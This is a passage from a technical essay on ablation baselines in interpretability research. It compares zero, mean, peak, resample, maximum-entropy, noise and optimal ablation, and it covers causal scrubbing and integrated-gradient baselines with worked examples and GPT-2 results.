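Peak ablation did slightly less damage than mean ablation in Mistral, and in RoBERTa at 50%. At 90%, mean ablation did less damage in RoBERTa, and the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation in ViT were not statistically significant. Pochinkov and colleagues concluded that the best choice depends on the model. The similar results are unsurprising because most of the neurons had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, where the mean, the mode and zero coincide. Only a minority resembled component A, with two peaks away from zero.

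The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about resampling from a task's data, because the comparison changed the reference distribution as well as the method. The replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or random pixels, while the means and peaks came from the dataset itself.

Component A's two values are equally common, so either can serve as the mode. Replacing A with either one leaves the squared readout at 1, which removes the spurious effect. With the original linear readout, though, replacing A with 9 gives a score of 2, while replacing it with the mean gives 1. The mode can also be unstable. A shift from 51% of inputs giving 9 to 51% giving 11 changes the mode from 9 to 11, but moves the mean only from 9.98 to 10.02.

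If peak ablation takes the mode of each number in an attention head's vector separately, it can give the same head different scores in two equivalent networks, much as zero ablation does after a shift. We can rotate the head's vector and undo the rotation in the matrix that multiplies it without changing the model's output on any input. The mean vector rotates with the activations, but the vector of separate modes generally doesn't. The separate modes may also form a combination that never occurs in the head's activations.

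A component's "typical" activation can be the mean, which has the smallest average squared distance from its activations, or the mode, which is the most common value. "Typical" can also mean varying as the component ordinarily varies, which requires a sample rather than a constant. Component A's ordinary behaviour doesn't favour any of these meanings, and it doesn't determine the reference distribution either. If A contributes 9 on three quarters of the reference inputs and averages 11 on the rest, its mean is 9.5, but a researcher who writes the prompts chooses that proportion.

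## Activations resampled from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, called the donor. The activation still varies over its usual range, but it no longer depends on the input the model is processing.

The fullest argument for this baseline comes from *Causal scrubbing*, a series of posts that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. It starts from what researchers mean when they claim that a component doesn't matter. They can't mean that later layers ignore its output completely, because then they could replace the output with an enormous number and nothing would change. In practice, that would wreck the model's behaviour. The more plausible claim is that later layers may need the component to produce values of the usual kind, but the behaviour doesn't depend on which of those values it produces for a particular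 input. If so, its activation on any other input should do just as well. For every pair of inputs x and x′ in the distribution,

M_A(x, A(x′)) = M(x).

Zero and mean ablation test this equation only if zero or the mean is one of A's ordinary activations. Otherwise, they test whether a slightly different model, with A switched off, would behave the same way.

### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to a whole hypothesis about how a model works. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's actual computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and a mapping from the simpler graph to parts of the model. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at each node, and the method swaps activations between those inputs.

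The post's example is a model that takes three numbers as input. Under the hypothesis, component A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B records whether the second is, and D records whether at least one of them is; component C and the third number are irrelevant. A test might start from the input (5, 6, 7).

1. Work backwards from the output. D should record "yes" for (5, 6, 7), so pick another input for which it should also record "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
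2. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is above 3, so take A's activation from another input where that is true, such as (9, 2, 1). Only the 9 should matter to A, so give A the second and third numbers of some unrelated input.
3. The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not above 3, so take B's activation from an input such as (1, 3, 6), again changing the numbers that B should ignore.
4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
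5. Compute D from these activations, then the output, then the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, D still records "yes". The researcher repeats the procedure with many random choices and compares the average loss with the model's ordinary loss. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the method intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit. Ablating one component is the special case in which the hypothesis is only that this component is irrelevant.

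Redwood reported the results as a percentage of loss recovered:

100 × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels. The researchers tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They had claims about which three heads pass information to the output and about what those heads respond to. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the full version recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, and the full version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

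They also tested the standard account of induction heads, in which a head continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. A simple version recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. Letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with some other changes, raised the figure to 86%.

The choice of donors can also show what a component represents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied eleven channels that seemed to track where the cheese was in a maze. Replacing their activations with those from another maze hardly affected the network's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place, but changed it significantly if the cheese was elsewhere. This is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location and little else that the network uses.

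### Two arguments against fixed values

A module's mean activation may never occur, and *Causal scrubbing* argues that fixed values can also affect performance unpredictably. For example, one model predicts higher numbers when a researcher sets an irrelevant module to its mean. Resampling avoids this unpredictability because if a module has no effect at any of its ordinary values, replacing one of those values with another doesn't change the model's output.

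The other argument is that fixed values remove variation that the model uses. It depends on the three-module example, in which a model trained with dropout relies on M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is zero. Suppose M2 contributes −1 or 1 equally often, and M3 supplies 0.9 of M2's contribution when it takes over. Setting M2 to zero, which is also its mean, changes the output by 0.1, so the squared change is 0.01. Resampling M2 leaves the output unchanged half the time and changes it by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2.

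Suppose M2 contributes 9 or 11 instead, M3 supplies 9.1 or 10.9 when it takes over, and later layers subtract 10. Setting M2's contribution to zero still activates the backup and changes the output by 0.1, but setting it to its mean doesn't activate the backup.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 contributes −1 or 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| M2 contributes 9 or 11 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |

Mean ablation removes all of M2's variation in both versions, but it fails to reveal M2's role only in the version where the mean is also the value that activates the backup. The example therefore shows a problem with using that particular value and gives little support to a general preference for resampling.

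Resampling doesn't help with M3 either, because replacing M3 with anything has no effect while M2 is working. GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well different methods find them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.691 with resampling, 0.753 with the mean and 0.603 with zero. The study's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored at least 0.941 with every baseline. For finding backups, the choice of which heads to ablate together mattered much more than what replaced their activations.

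### The donor's information

A resampled activation lacks information about the current input and carries information about the donor, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer, as in the test on athletes' sports. This happens even with a linear readout. Component B from the earlier example scores 4 under mean ablation and 8 under resampling, and the extra 4 comes entirely from the donor's variation.

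In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) show when this makes a difference. They gave language models a few labelled sentences in the prompt and asked for the label of a new one. In a keep-only test, they replaced the output of every attention head outside their circuit and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. When the labels were ordinary words, this margin was 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower with resampled outputs than with mean outputs (0.7 nats is about a factor of two in the ratio of the two probabilities). When the labels were symbols, the margin was no lower with resampled outputs.

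Half of the donors had the other label as their answer. That can hurt the model only if heads outside the circuit carry evidence about the answer, and Gao and Gao found that they do for words but not for symbols. Many weak heads can promote a word like "animal", whereas only a few heads will copy an arbitrary token. The extra damage is therefore evidence against the claim that the other heads don't matter. But the lower margin is a poor measure of how well the circuit works alone, because those heads promote the wrong label half the time.

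Whether donors push the model toward the right or wrong answer also depends on how the researcher picks them. Gao and Gao originally took each donor from the next prompt in their dataset. For word labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the donors favoured the wrong answer. For invented labels, it used a different pair of labels assigned in the same way, so the donors could only help the right answer. After they matched donors on the set of labels, one result reversed, with the circuit's score on invented labels in Qwen3-4B falling from +0.49 to −0.28.

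### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can pass a resampling test if the swaps help on some inputs as much as they hurt on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings were known. The method worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, giving the correct order a loss of 0 and higher losses to orders further from the truth.

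Another program sums a list whose last entry is always −1 or 1, then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis that the last entry is irrelevant is false. Resampling that entry leaves the error at 2 half the time, cuts it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

Replacing the last entry with its mean, 0, has the same weakness as resampling, since the error becomes 1 or 3, which also averages 2. The problem comes from comparing average losses. Comparing the program's outputs before and after the swap instead gives an average change of 1, which shows that the last entry is relevant. Searching for the worst permitted swap also shows this, because always substituting 1 raises the average error to 3.

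*Causal scrubbing* prefers average loss because an explanation that had to match every output would also have to account for noise. That is reasonable if the researcher wants to explain only why the loss is low. Here, scrambling the last entry doesn't change the average loss. But the claim that the program ignores the last entry is about its outputs, so a researcher who makes that claim should test the outputs.

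Comparing outputs doesn't expose every false hypothesis. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a program that computes 1/x₀ at a node hypothesized to compute x₀. Any donor input with the same x₀ as the original also has the same 1/x₀, so the swap changes nothing. Resampling can show that a component distinguishes the right inputs, but not what form the information takes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests of such hypotheses. One of the method's developers suggested in a comment that causal scrubbing is best regarded as calculating a strong prediction of a hypothesis, since false hypotheses can make true predictions.

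### Which inputs can be donors

Resampling can detect only information that differs between the original input and the donor. If three hypothetical heads in the indirect object task each carried one piece of information, the results would depend on the donors as follows.

| The head signals only | General text | Original task prompts | Three-name prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| that a name comes next | detected | missed | missed |
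| that one name occurs twice | detected | missed | detected |
| which name occurs twice | detected | detected | detected |

Resampling from general text, or from the model's training data, is the broadest test, and a head that passes it is irrelevant in a strong sense. But if the head fails, the result doesn't show which kind of information it carries. Resampling from task prompts tests whether the head helps the model tell one prompt in the task from another. Resampling from altered prompts tests whether the head carries what the researcher altered, and misses anything the alteration left unchanged. In the maze experiment, the cheese channels would have seemed irrelevant if the cheese had been in the same corner of every maze.

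Causal scrubbing draws its donors from the same dataset on which it measures the behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that the choice of dataset determines which aspects of induction an explanation has to cover. They wanted to understand how the model selects when to use induction as well as how it carries it out, so they chose web text ending in tokens after which induction is often useful, including cases where it would give the wrong answer. If induction had been right for every prompt, every donor would have carried the same signal to use it, and the test would not have detected that signal.

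A broad dataset can still lack the donor inputs that a detailed hypothesis needs. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so there is nothing to swap it with. The method also requires exact matches, so it is awkward to apply to a component that records a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of open parentheses.

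The sampling rule affects the result even when the data are fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resampled sparse features in GPT-2 under three rules. The first could replace any activation with any other, including zero. The second left zeros alone and replaced positive activations only with positive ones, and the third also matched the donor's position in the text. The study then ranked the features by importance, and 4%, 83% and 87% of the top 50, respectively, met its criterion for being "shared". The first rule can switch a feature on or off, while the other two change only how strongly an active feature fires, so they test different things.

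The name "resample ablation" does not reflect these differences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it to mean replacing an activation with the one from a paired, altered prompt, which is a matched counterfactual rather than a random draw.

### One donor or several

A researcher who resamples several components must also decide whether to take all their activations from the same donor input. Suppose component P contributes 1 or −1 equally often, and component R always contributes the opposite. With a shared donor, the two still cancel and the output doesn't change. With separate donors, they cancel only half the time and otherwise add up to 2 or −2, so the average squared change in the output is 2. A shared donor therefore tests whether the pair's combined contribution matters, while separate donors also test whether it matters that the activations of P and R come from the same input.

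*Causal scrubbing* describes these choices as "subtly different hypotheses" and considers all of them reasonable. By default, it uses one donor for all the irrelevant components that feed directly into the same node, and separate donors for different nodes. It doesn't give every irrelevant component its own donor, partly because the result would depend on how the researcher divides up the model. If P and R were redrawn as a single node, P and R would have to share a donor, although the model would be the same. It also aims to keep some of the usual correlations between the combined activations, though the post leaves open which ones matter. ACDC, a circuit-finding algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), uses the same donor for every component outside the circuit.

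Separate donors can also improve a model's performance for irrelevant reasons, the same fault that *Causal scrubbing* finds with fixed values. Suppose two components each add the same unwanted error, 1 or −1, to a prediction. Their combined error is 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4, and a shared donor doesn't change this. With separate donors, the two errors cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 2. An explanation that ignores the correlation would then recover more than 100% of the loss. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges this problem and proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis, such as a requirement that the two components share a donor.

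### Irrelevance and importance

Resampling directly tests whether a component is irrelevant, which no constant does. A component is irrelevant if swapping its activations between inputs never changes the output, and resampling performs those swaps. If the researcher compares outputs and tries every donor, the score is zero if and only if the component is irrelevant. Mean ablation can overstate or understate a component's effect. It gave a score of 1 to component A with the squared readout, where no swap changes the output, and only 0.01 to M2, where half the swaps do.

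The proportions in the reference distribution don't affect this test either. If component A contributes 9 on three quarters of the inputs and 11 on the rest, its resample score with a linear readout is 1.5 rather than 2. But with any readout, the score is zero only if the output is the same for 9 and 11, however common each value is. The researcher still has to choose which inputs can be donors and whether components share donors, but both choices help define what the component is claimed to be irrelevant to. Once the claim specifies them, resampling is the privileged baseline for testing it.

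That justification doesn't extend to measuring importance. The difference between 1.5 and 2 reflects only the mix of inputs, and half of either score comes from the donor. A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one of its developers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. They would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but they could not say whether 50% meant it was mostly right or basically wrong. Swaps in a real network nearly always change the output at least slightly, so researchers must usually decide how small an effect has to be before they can call a component irrelevant.

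## Uninformative and maximum-entropy baselines

A resampled activation can push the model towards the donor's answer. One response is to look for an uninformative baseline, which is supposed to favour no particular answer.

Researchers have taken "uninformative" to mean an input that looks blank to a person, an input that leaves the model undecided, or the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. The last two rely on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their entropy is

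H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

### Inputs that look blank

Most work on blank baselines concerns image classifiers and asks which pixels a prediction depends on. A standard method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ and gradually blends it into the actual image x. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how sharply the output f would change with each pixel. The score of pixel i is

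(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the way),

and the scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′).

If the baseline is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit however much the model relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts don't show up as important. The paper also describes a hypothetical medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, even though zero may look like a missing value. With a zero baseline, a patient who had that reading would get an importance score of zero for it.

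Their alternatives to black each depend on a different assumption about missing pixels.

| Baseline image | Assumption about a missing pixel | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant valid colour | It is as different as possible from the actual pixel | The baseline still shows the object's outlines |
| Blurred image | It resembles its neighbours | Pixels that match their neighbours may get too little credit |
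| Uniform noise | Every value is equally likely | Some pixels match the baseline by chance and get no credit |
| Gaussian noise around the image | It varies around its actual value, independently of its neighbours | Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated |
| Training images | It varies as it does in the training data | The scores need many samples to settle |

Sturmfels and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attribution scores from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the score of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, so the results may partly reflect a match between the baseline and the removal method. They didn't conclude that any baseline was best. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution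 via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) avoids picking one by weighting several, including black, white and random noise, according to a fitness score, but that score must still be chosen.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier confidently predicted a class for most of the blank images they tried, so an image that looks blank to a person may not be uninformative to a model. They also found a trade-off, in which baselines that removed more of the evidence for a class produced images less like the training data.

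Their own baseline improved on this trade-off. They adjusted an image until the activations entering the model's last layer were as close to zero as possible. The result varied so much between models that they think no single image can carry zero information for every model. Even for one model, zero activations don't guarantee a neutral output, because the last layer adds a bias to each class's score. With biases of 2 and 0, a two-class model would give the first class a probability of 88% on this "empty" image. Moving a constant from the activations into the biases would also change which image counts as empty, a problem zero ablation shares.

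An uninformative baseline is no easier to find when the inputs are vectors that another network has computed. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on microscope slides of tumours, warns that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning among such inputs and that the dataset mean often favours the more common class.

### Inputs that leave the model undecided

Tan (2022) argues in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that a baseline should be uninformative to the model rather than to people. Tan's baseline is the input that maximises the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. The method starts from some image and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this entropy. The search doesn't use the image under study, so the same baseline can be used for all of a model's predictions.

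Tan first tested the idea on small artificial datasets where the features that determined the label were known. The baselines that gave the most accurate attributions were close to those with the highest output entropy. Tan then compared baselines on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The table gives mean scores; higher is better.

| Model | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy, same value for every pixel | Best other baseline |
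|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.321 | 0.277 | 0.274 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.531 (zero) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.445 | 0.390 | 0.451 (Gaussian noise) |

The scoring test favours Tan's baseline because it replaces important pixels with that same baseline and measures how much certainty the output loses. The two wins are therefore weak evidence. Even with this advantage, Tan's baseline scored worse than Gaussian noise on ResNet18.

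A bigger problem is that many inputs can leave a model equally undecided. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, note that even a single-layer network has infinitely many neutral inputs if it takes more than one continuous feature. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by adding two activations, a₁ and a₂, and is undecided when they sum to zero. Their actual values are 3 and 1. Each contributes its actual value minus its baseline value.

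| Baseline (a₁, a₂) | Contribution of a₁ | Contribution of a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 1 | 3 |

All three baselines give each answer a probability of 50%, the maximum-entropy output, but which activation matters more depends on the baseline. Gradient ascent would stop at one of these baselines, or at another pair of activations with the same output, depending on where it started.

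Choosing between these baselines requires an extra rule. Izzo and colleagues set every feature to the same percentile of its distribution, or to the mirror-image percentile if the feature counts against the answer, and adjust the percentile until the output is neutral. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) choose the point closest to the input where the output is neutral, provided that it lies within the range of the data.

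In the example, the closest undecided point is (1, −1), but that depends on the units. Halving the unit for a₁ would change its value from 3 to 6, and the closest undecided point would then give contributions of 0.8 and 3.2 in the original units. Percentiles don't change with the units, but they require a reference distribution.

More recent methods start the search for a baseline from the input under study. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) changes the input in the direction that most reduces the model's confidence. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify only the final prediction, with equal probability for every class, and move the image step by step towards it. Their method did best on a test of attribution sizes for five of six image classifiers, although a method based on blurring did best on two other tests, which also used blurring. Although the target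 prediction is unique, the final image depends on the smoothing, the limits on step size and the way the image is represented, and its prediction may not quite match the target.

### Undecided between which answers?

The target prediction also depends on how the researcher lists the possible answers. Martino and Tschiatschek offer a faster version of their method that groups all the classes except one into "the rest". With 1,000 classes, it gives the single class a target probability of 1/1000, whereas the maximum-entropy prediction for two outcomes is 1/2. Their choice is sensible, but maximizing entropy gives no reason to count 1,000 classes rather than two.

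In the indirect object task, an uninformative output could give equal probabilities to "Mary" and "John" or to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The second would be a strange default for a language model, since some words are far more common than others even when the context is unknown.

Izzo and colleagues define a neutral output as the point at which the user's decision would change, so it need not have maximum entropy. For a lender that rejects anyone with more than a 20% chance of default, the neutral output is 20%.

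### Undecided outputs and single components

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea inside a network. For the last layer of a two-class model, its maximum-entropy baseline replaces the whole layer's activation with one that gives each class a probability of 50%.

An undecided output is a poor target when replacing only one component of many, because with a linear readout it gives every component the same importance. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and the others add 3 between them. To leave the model undecided, the replacement would have to contribute −3, which is strong evidence for "John" and shifts the output by 4. Replacing any other component would also have to shift the output by 4 to bring the total to zero.

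### The most spread-out distribution

Maximum entropy is also a general rule for assigning probabilities. Among the distributions that fit the known facts, it selects the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would add an unsupported assumption. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the method's swaps follow this rule.

Causal scrubbing runs different parts of the model on different inputs, so each run uses a set of inputs rather than one. The hypothesis constrains how these sets are drawn: at each of its nodes, every combination of incoming values must occur as often as it does when the whole model runs on a single input from the dataset. By the theorem, causal scrubbing draws the sets from a distribution with the highest entropy possible under these constraints. If the number of possible inputs is finite, no other distribution that meets the constraints has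 entropy as high.

The proof works back from the output. At each node, the method chooses the incoming values using only the value the node should have. The constraints fix how much uncertainty remains about the incoming values once the node's value is set. Any further dependence on choices at other nodes would make the full set of choices more predictable and so reduce its entropy.

For example, suppose there are four equally common inputs, so a randomly chosen input has an entropy of 2 bits. If a component is irrelevant, its donor can be any of the four, and the original and donor together have an entropy of 4 bits. If the component matters only through a yes-or-no property that two of the inputs have, the donor must match the original on that property, and the total is 3 bits. If every detail matters, the donor must be the original input, and the total is 2 bits.

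Resampling is therefore the maximum-entropy choice once a researcher has fixed the data distribution and the hypothesis, but the maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine either of them. The choice also depends on which facts about the component the researcher treats as known. Component A from the earlier examples contributes 9 or 11 equally often, and the table shows its maximum-entropy baseline given different known facts. The scores are average squared changes in the output, for the linear readout and for the readout (a − 10)².

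| Known facts about A | Maximum-entropy replacement | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each value occurs | 9 or 11, equally often | 2 | 0 |
| Mean 10 and variance 1 | Normal distribution | 2 | 2 |
| Always between 9 and 11 | Uniform from 9 to 11 | 1.33 | 0.53 |

With the squared readout, only the first replacement correctly shows that A is irrelevant, because it uses only values that A produces, but entropy gives no reason to prefer that replacement.

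### Ignorance depends on the scale

Maximum entropy has another difficulty with continuous quantities. Suppose a researcher knows only that an activation lies between 1 and 9. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a mean of 5. But knowing nothing more about the activation also means knowing nothing more about its logarithm, and spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm gives a mean of

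(9 − 1) / ln 9 ≈ 3.64.

The probability that the activation is below 3 is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. Each distribution has maximum entropy on its own scale, and ignorance is no reason to prefer either scale. Uniform image noise has the same problem. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so noise that is uniform in the stored values isn't uniform in the amount of light.

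Resampling avoids this problem because it draws from a list of inputs, and the donor input's activation is the same whether a researcher records it directly or as a logarithm. The theorem about causal scrubbing also concerns distributions over inputs, and a language model has only finitely many inputs of a given length.

### Gaussian noise

Adding random noise is a practical way to disrupt information without choosing a blank baseline. Gaussian noise has the highest entropy for a given variance, but the researcher must still choose the variance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tests a common recipe that adds noise to the embeddings of the most important words in a prompt, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

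In one experiment, they disrupted the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", either by adding noise or by replacing it with another subject, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". When they restored groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around the sixteenth layer. Across different group sizes, this peak was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced subjects. In some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

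The two methods also identified different heads in the indirect object task. With noise, a head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name seemed to harm performance on some measures, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's mechanisms by giving its layers unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend replacing words instead.

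A rough calculation suggests that this much noise doesn't remove the original word either. An embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. If they varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, two words' embeddings would typically be about 57 units apart. The noise would have to move an embedding more than 28 units toward a particular wrong word to bring it closer to that word than to the original. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 3, so this would be a move of more than nine standard deviations. Real embeddings are correlated, which reduces the margin, but someone with a list of the embeddings could probably still identify the original word almost every time. The noise makes the word hard for the model to use but leaves most of the information about it in place.

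## The constant that harms the model least

Noise disrupts a model but leaves information in place. Li and Janson instead want to remove everything a component passes on about the input while disrupting the rest of the computation as little as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with whichever constant keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals. They argue that it shows how well, at best, the model could have done on the task without the component.

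### From the question to a baseline

Li and Janson read each part of the question as a constraint.

- "How well" means the average loss over the task's inputs, measured against the original model's outputs.
- "The model" means that only this component's activation changes and everything else stays fixed.
- "Without the component" means that the replacement carries no information about the input, so the method must be a total ablation.
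- "At best" means choosing the total ablation with the lowest loss.

Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total ablations. Resampling counts because a resampled activation carries information only about the donor. Noise and matched counterfactuals are partial ablations.

The last constraint matters most. Suppose two total ablations of the same component raise the loss by 5 and by 1. Both remove all of the component's information, so losing that information can explain at most 1 of the 5. The other 4 must come from the value the researcher put in.

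Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion, the loss of information that the model would have used, and spoofing, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. A resampled activation might make the model treat a sentence about Mary and John as one about Gary and Nora. It might also indicate Gary while every other component indicates Mary and John, and training has not shaped how later layers respond to that conflict.

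Every total ablation deletes all of a component's information, so on this account any difference between two of them comes from spoofing. The optimal constant spoofs least, for example by being a compromise between the possible inputs. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may still spoof a little. Suppose later layers give "Mary" a probability of 100% when a component is positive and "John" 100% otherwise. A model that had only lost the information should give each name 50%, but no constant produces that output.

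Training a model with dropout would also reduce spoofing, since later layers would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson object that retraining produces a different model. Dropout also tends to make components redundant, so it is harder to trace a behaviour to any of them.

### Why no total ablation does less damage

For any constant a, let

g(a) = average of L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ), over x drawn from D.

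The optimal constant, a*, is the value that makes g as small as possible, and g(a*) is the optimal gap.

Every total ablation draws its replacement value from some distribution Q, independently of the input. The runs that draw a particular value a therefore have the same mix of inputs as the whole task, so their average loss is g(a). The ablation's overall loss is the average of g(a) over the values drawn from Q. Since g(a) is never below g(a*), no total ablation can have a loss below g(a*).

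Component B from the earlier example, which contributes −2 or 2, illustrates the proof. Fixing it at either value gives an average squared shift of 8. Resampling averages over those two constants, so it also scores 8. Fixing it at 0 scores 4, the minimum. Since the mean is the best constant for this linear readout, using the least harmful constant gives components A and B the same scores as mean ablation, 1 and 4.

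The proof depends on independence. A matched counterfactual that leaves A's value unchanged scores 0, less than the optimal gap of 1, because it removes nothing.

More than one constant may achieve the same minimum score. With the readout (a − 10)², for example, 9 and 11 are both optimal replacements for A, and each gives a gap of 0, as resampling does.

The optimal gap also stays the same when a component's activations are shifted or rotated, because the best constant moves with them. Such changes can alter the component's score under zero or peak ablation.

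### Finding the constant

In a real network there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. They start with the component's mean over the task's prompts and run the model on a small batch with that value in place. They then calculate how the loss would change if each number in the constant rose slightly, adjust the numbers to lower the loss, and repeat with another batch.

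The tests of single components on the indirect object task used a separate trained constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. An attention head's constant has 64 numbers, like the head's own short vector, so it can't add anything to the residual stream that the head itself couldn't.

Gradient descent can settle on a constant that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and then the measured gap is too high. This can happen in the three-module example from *Causal scrubbing*, in the version where M2 contributes 9 or 11. The best constant is 0, which switches on the backup, but a search that starts at the mean, 10, stops there because every small step away makes the score worse.

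### How much lower the gap is in GPT-2

Li and Janson measured the gap for each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. The first row of the table gives the average gap across components. The second gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's gap, for the median component. The third gives each method's rank correlation with the matched counterfactual, which uses the activation from the same prompt with different names.

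| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Mean over altered prompts | Optimal | Matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the typical component, the gap under zero ablation is thus nine times the optimal gap, and the gap under mean ablation is three times the optimal gap. The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is no larger than either of these, but it doesn't establish how much smaller it will be. If Li and Janson are right about the two sources of damage, most of the gap that zero, mean and resample ablation measured on this task came from spoofing.

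The proof doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, which are partial ablations and could have done less damage because they leave some information in place. They did more damage, and Li and Janson take this in their conference slides as evidence that matched counterfactuals spoof as well. The difference is small for the median component but more than eightfold on average, so it must be concentrated in at most half of the components. Heads that carry names are likely candidates, since the altered prompt gives them the wrong names.

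The rank correlations are harder to interpret. Li and Janson compare the methods against the matched counterfactual because they consider it the best earlier measure of deletion. Optimal ablation agrees with it most closely. But the correlations don't show which of the two is right when they disagree, and Li and Janson think optimal ablation may be more accurate in those cases.

### Circuits and stored facts

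They also used optimal ablation to search for circuits on the indirect object task and the Greater-Than task. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" and should continue with a number above 12. Their search simultaneously learns the replacement constants and a probability of keeping each of the 32,491 connections between GPT-2 small's components.

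On the indirect object task, the best 1,000-connection circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under matched counterfactuals, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling. Some advantage over the mean is expected, since optimal ablation picks its constants to lower the loss. But in these tests each component had one constant for all token positions, while its mean could vary by position, so the proof doesn't guarantee that advantage.

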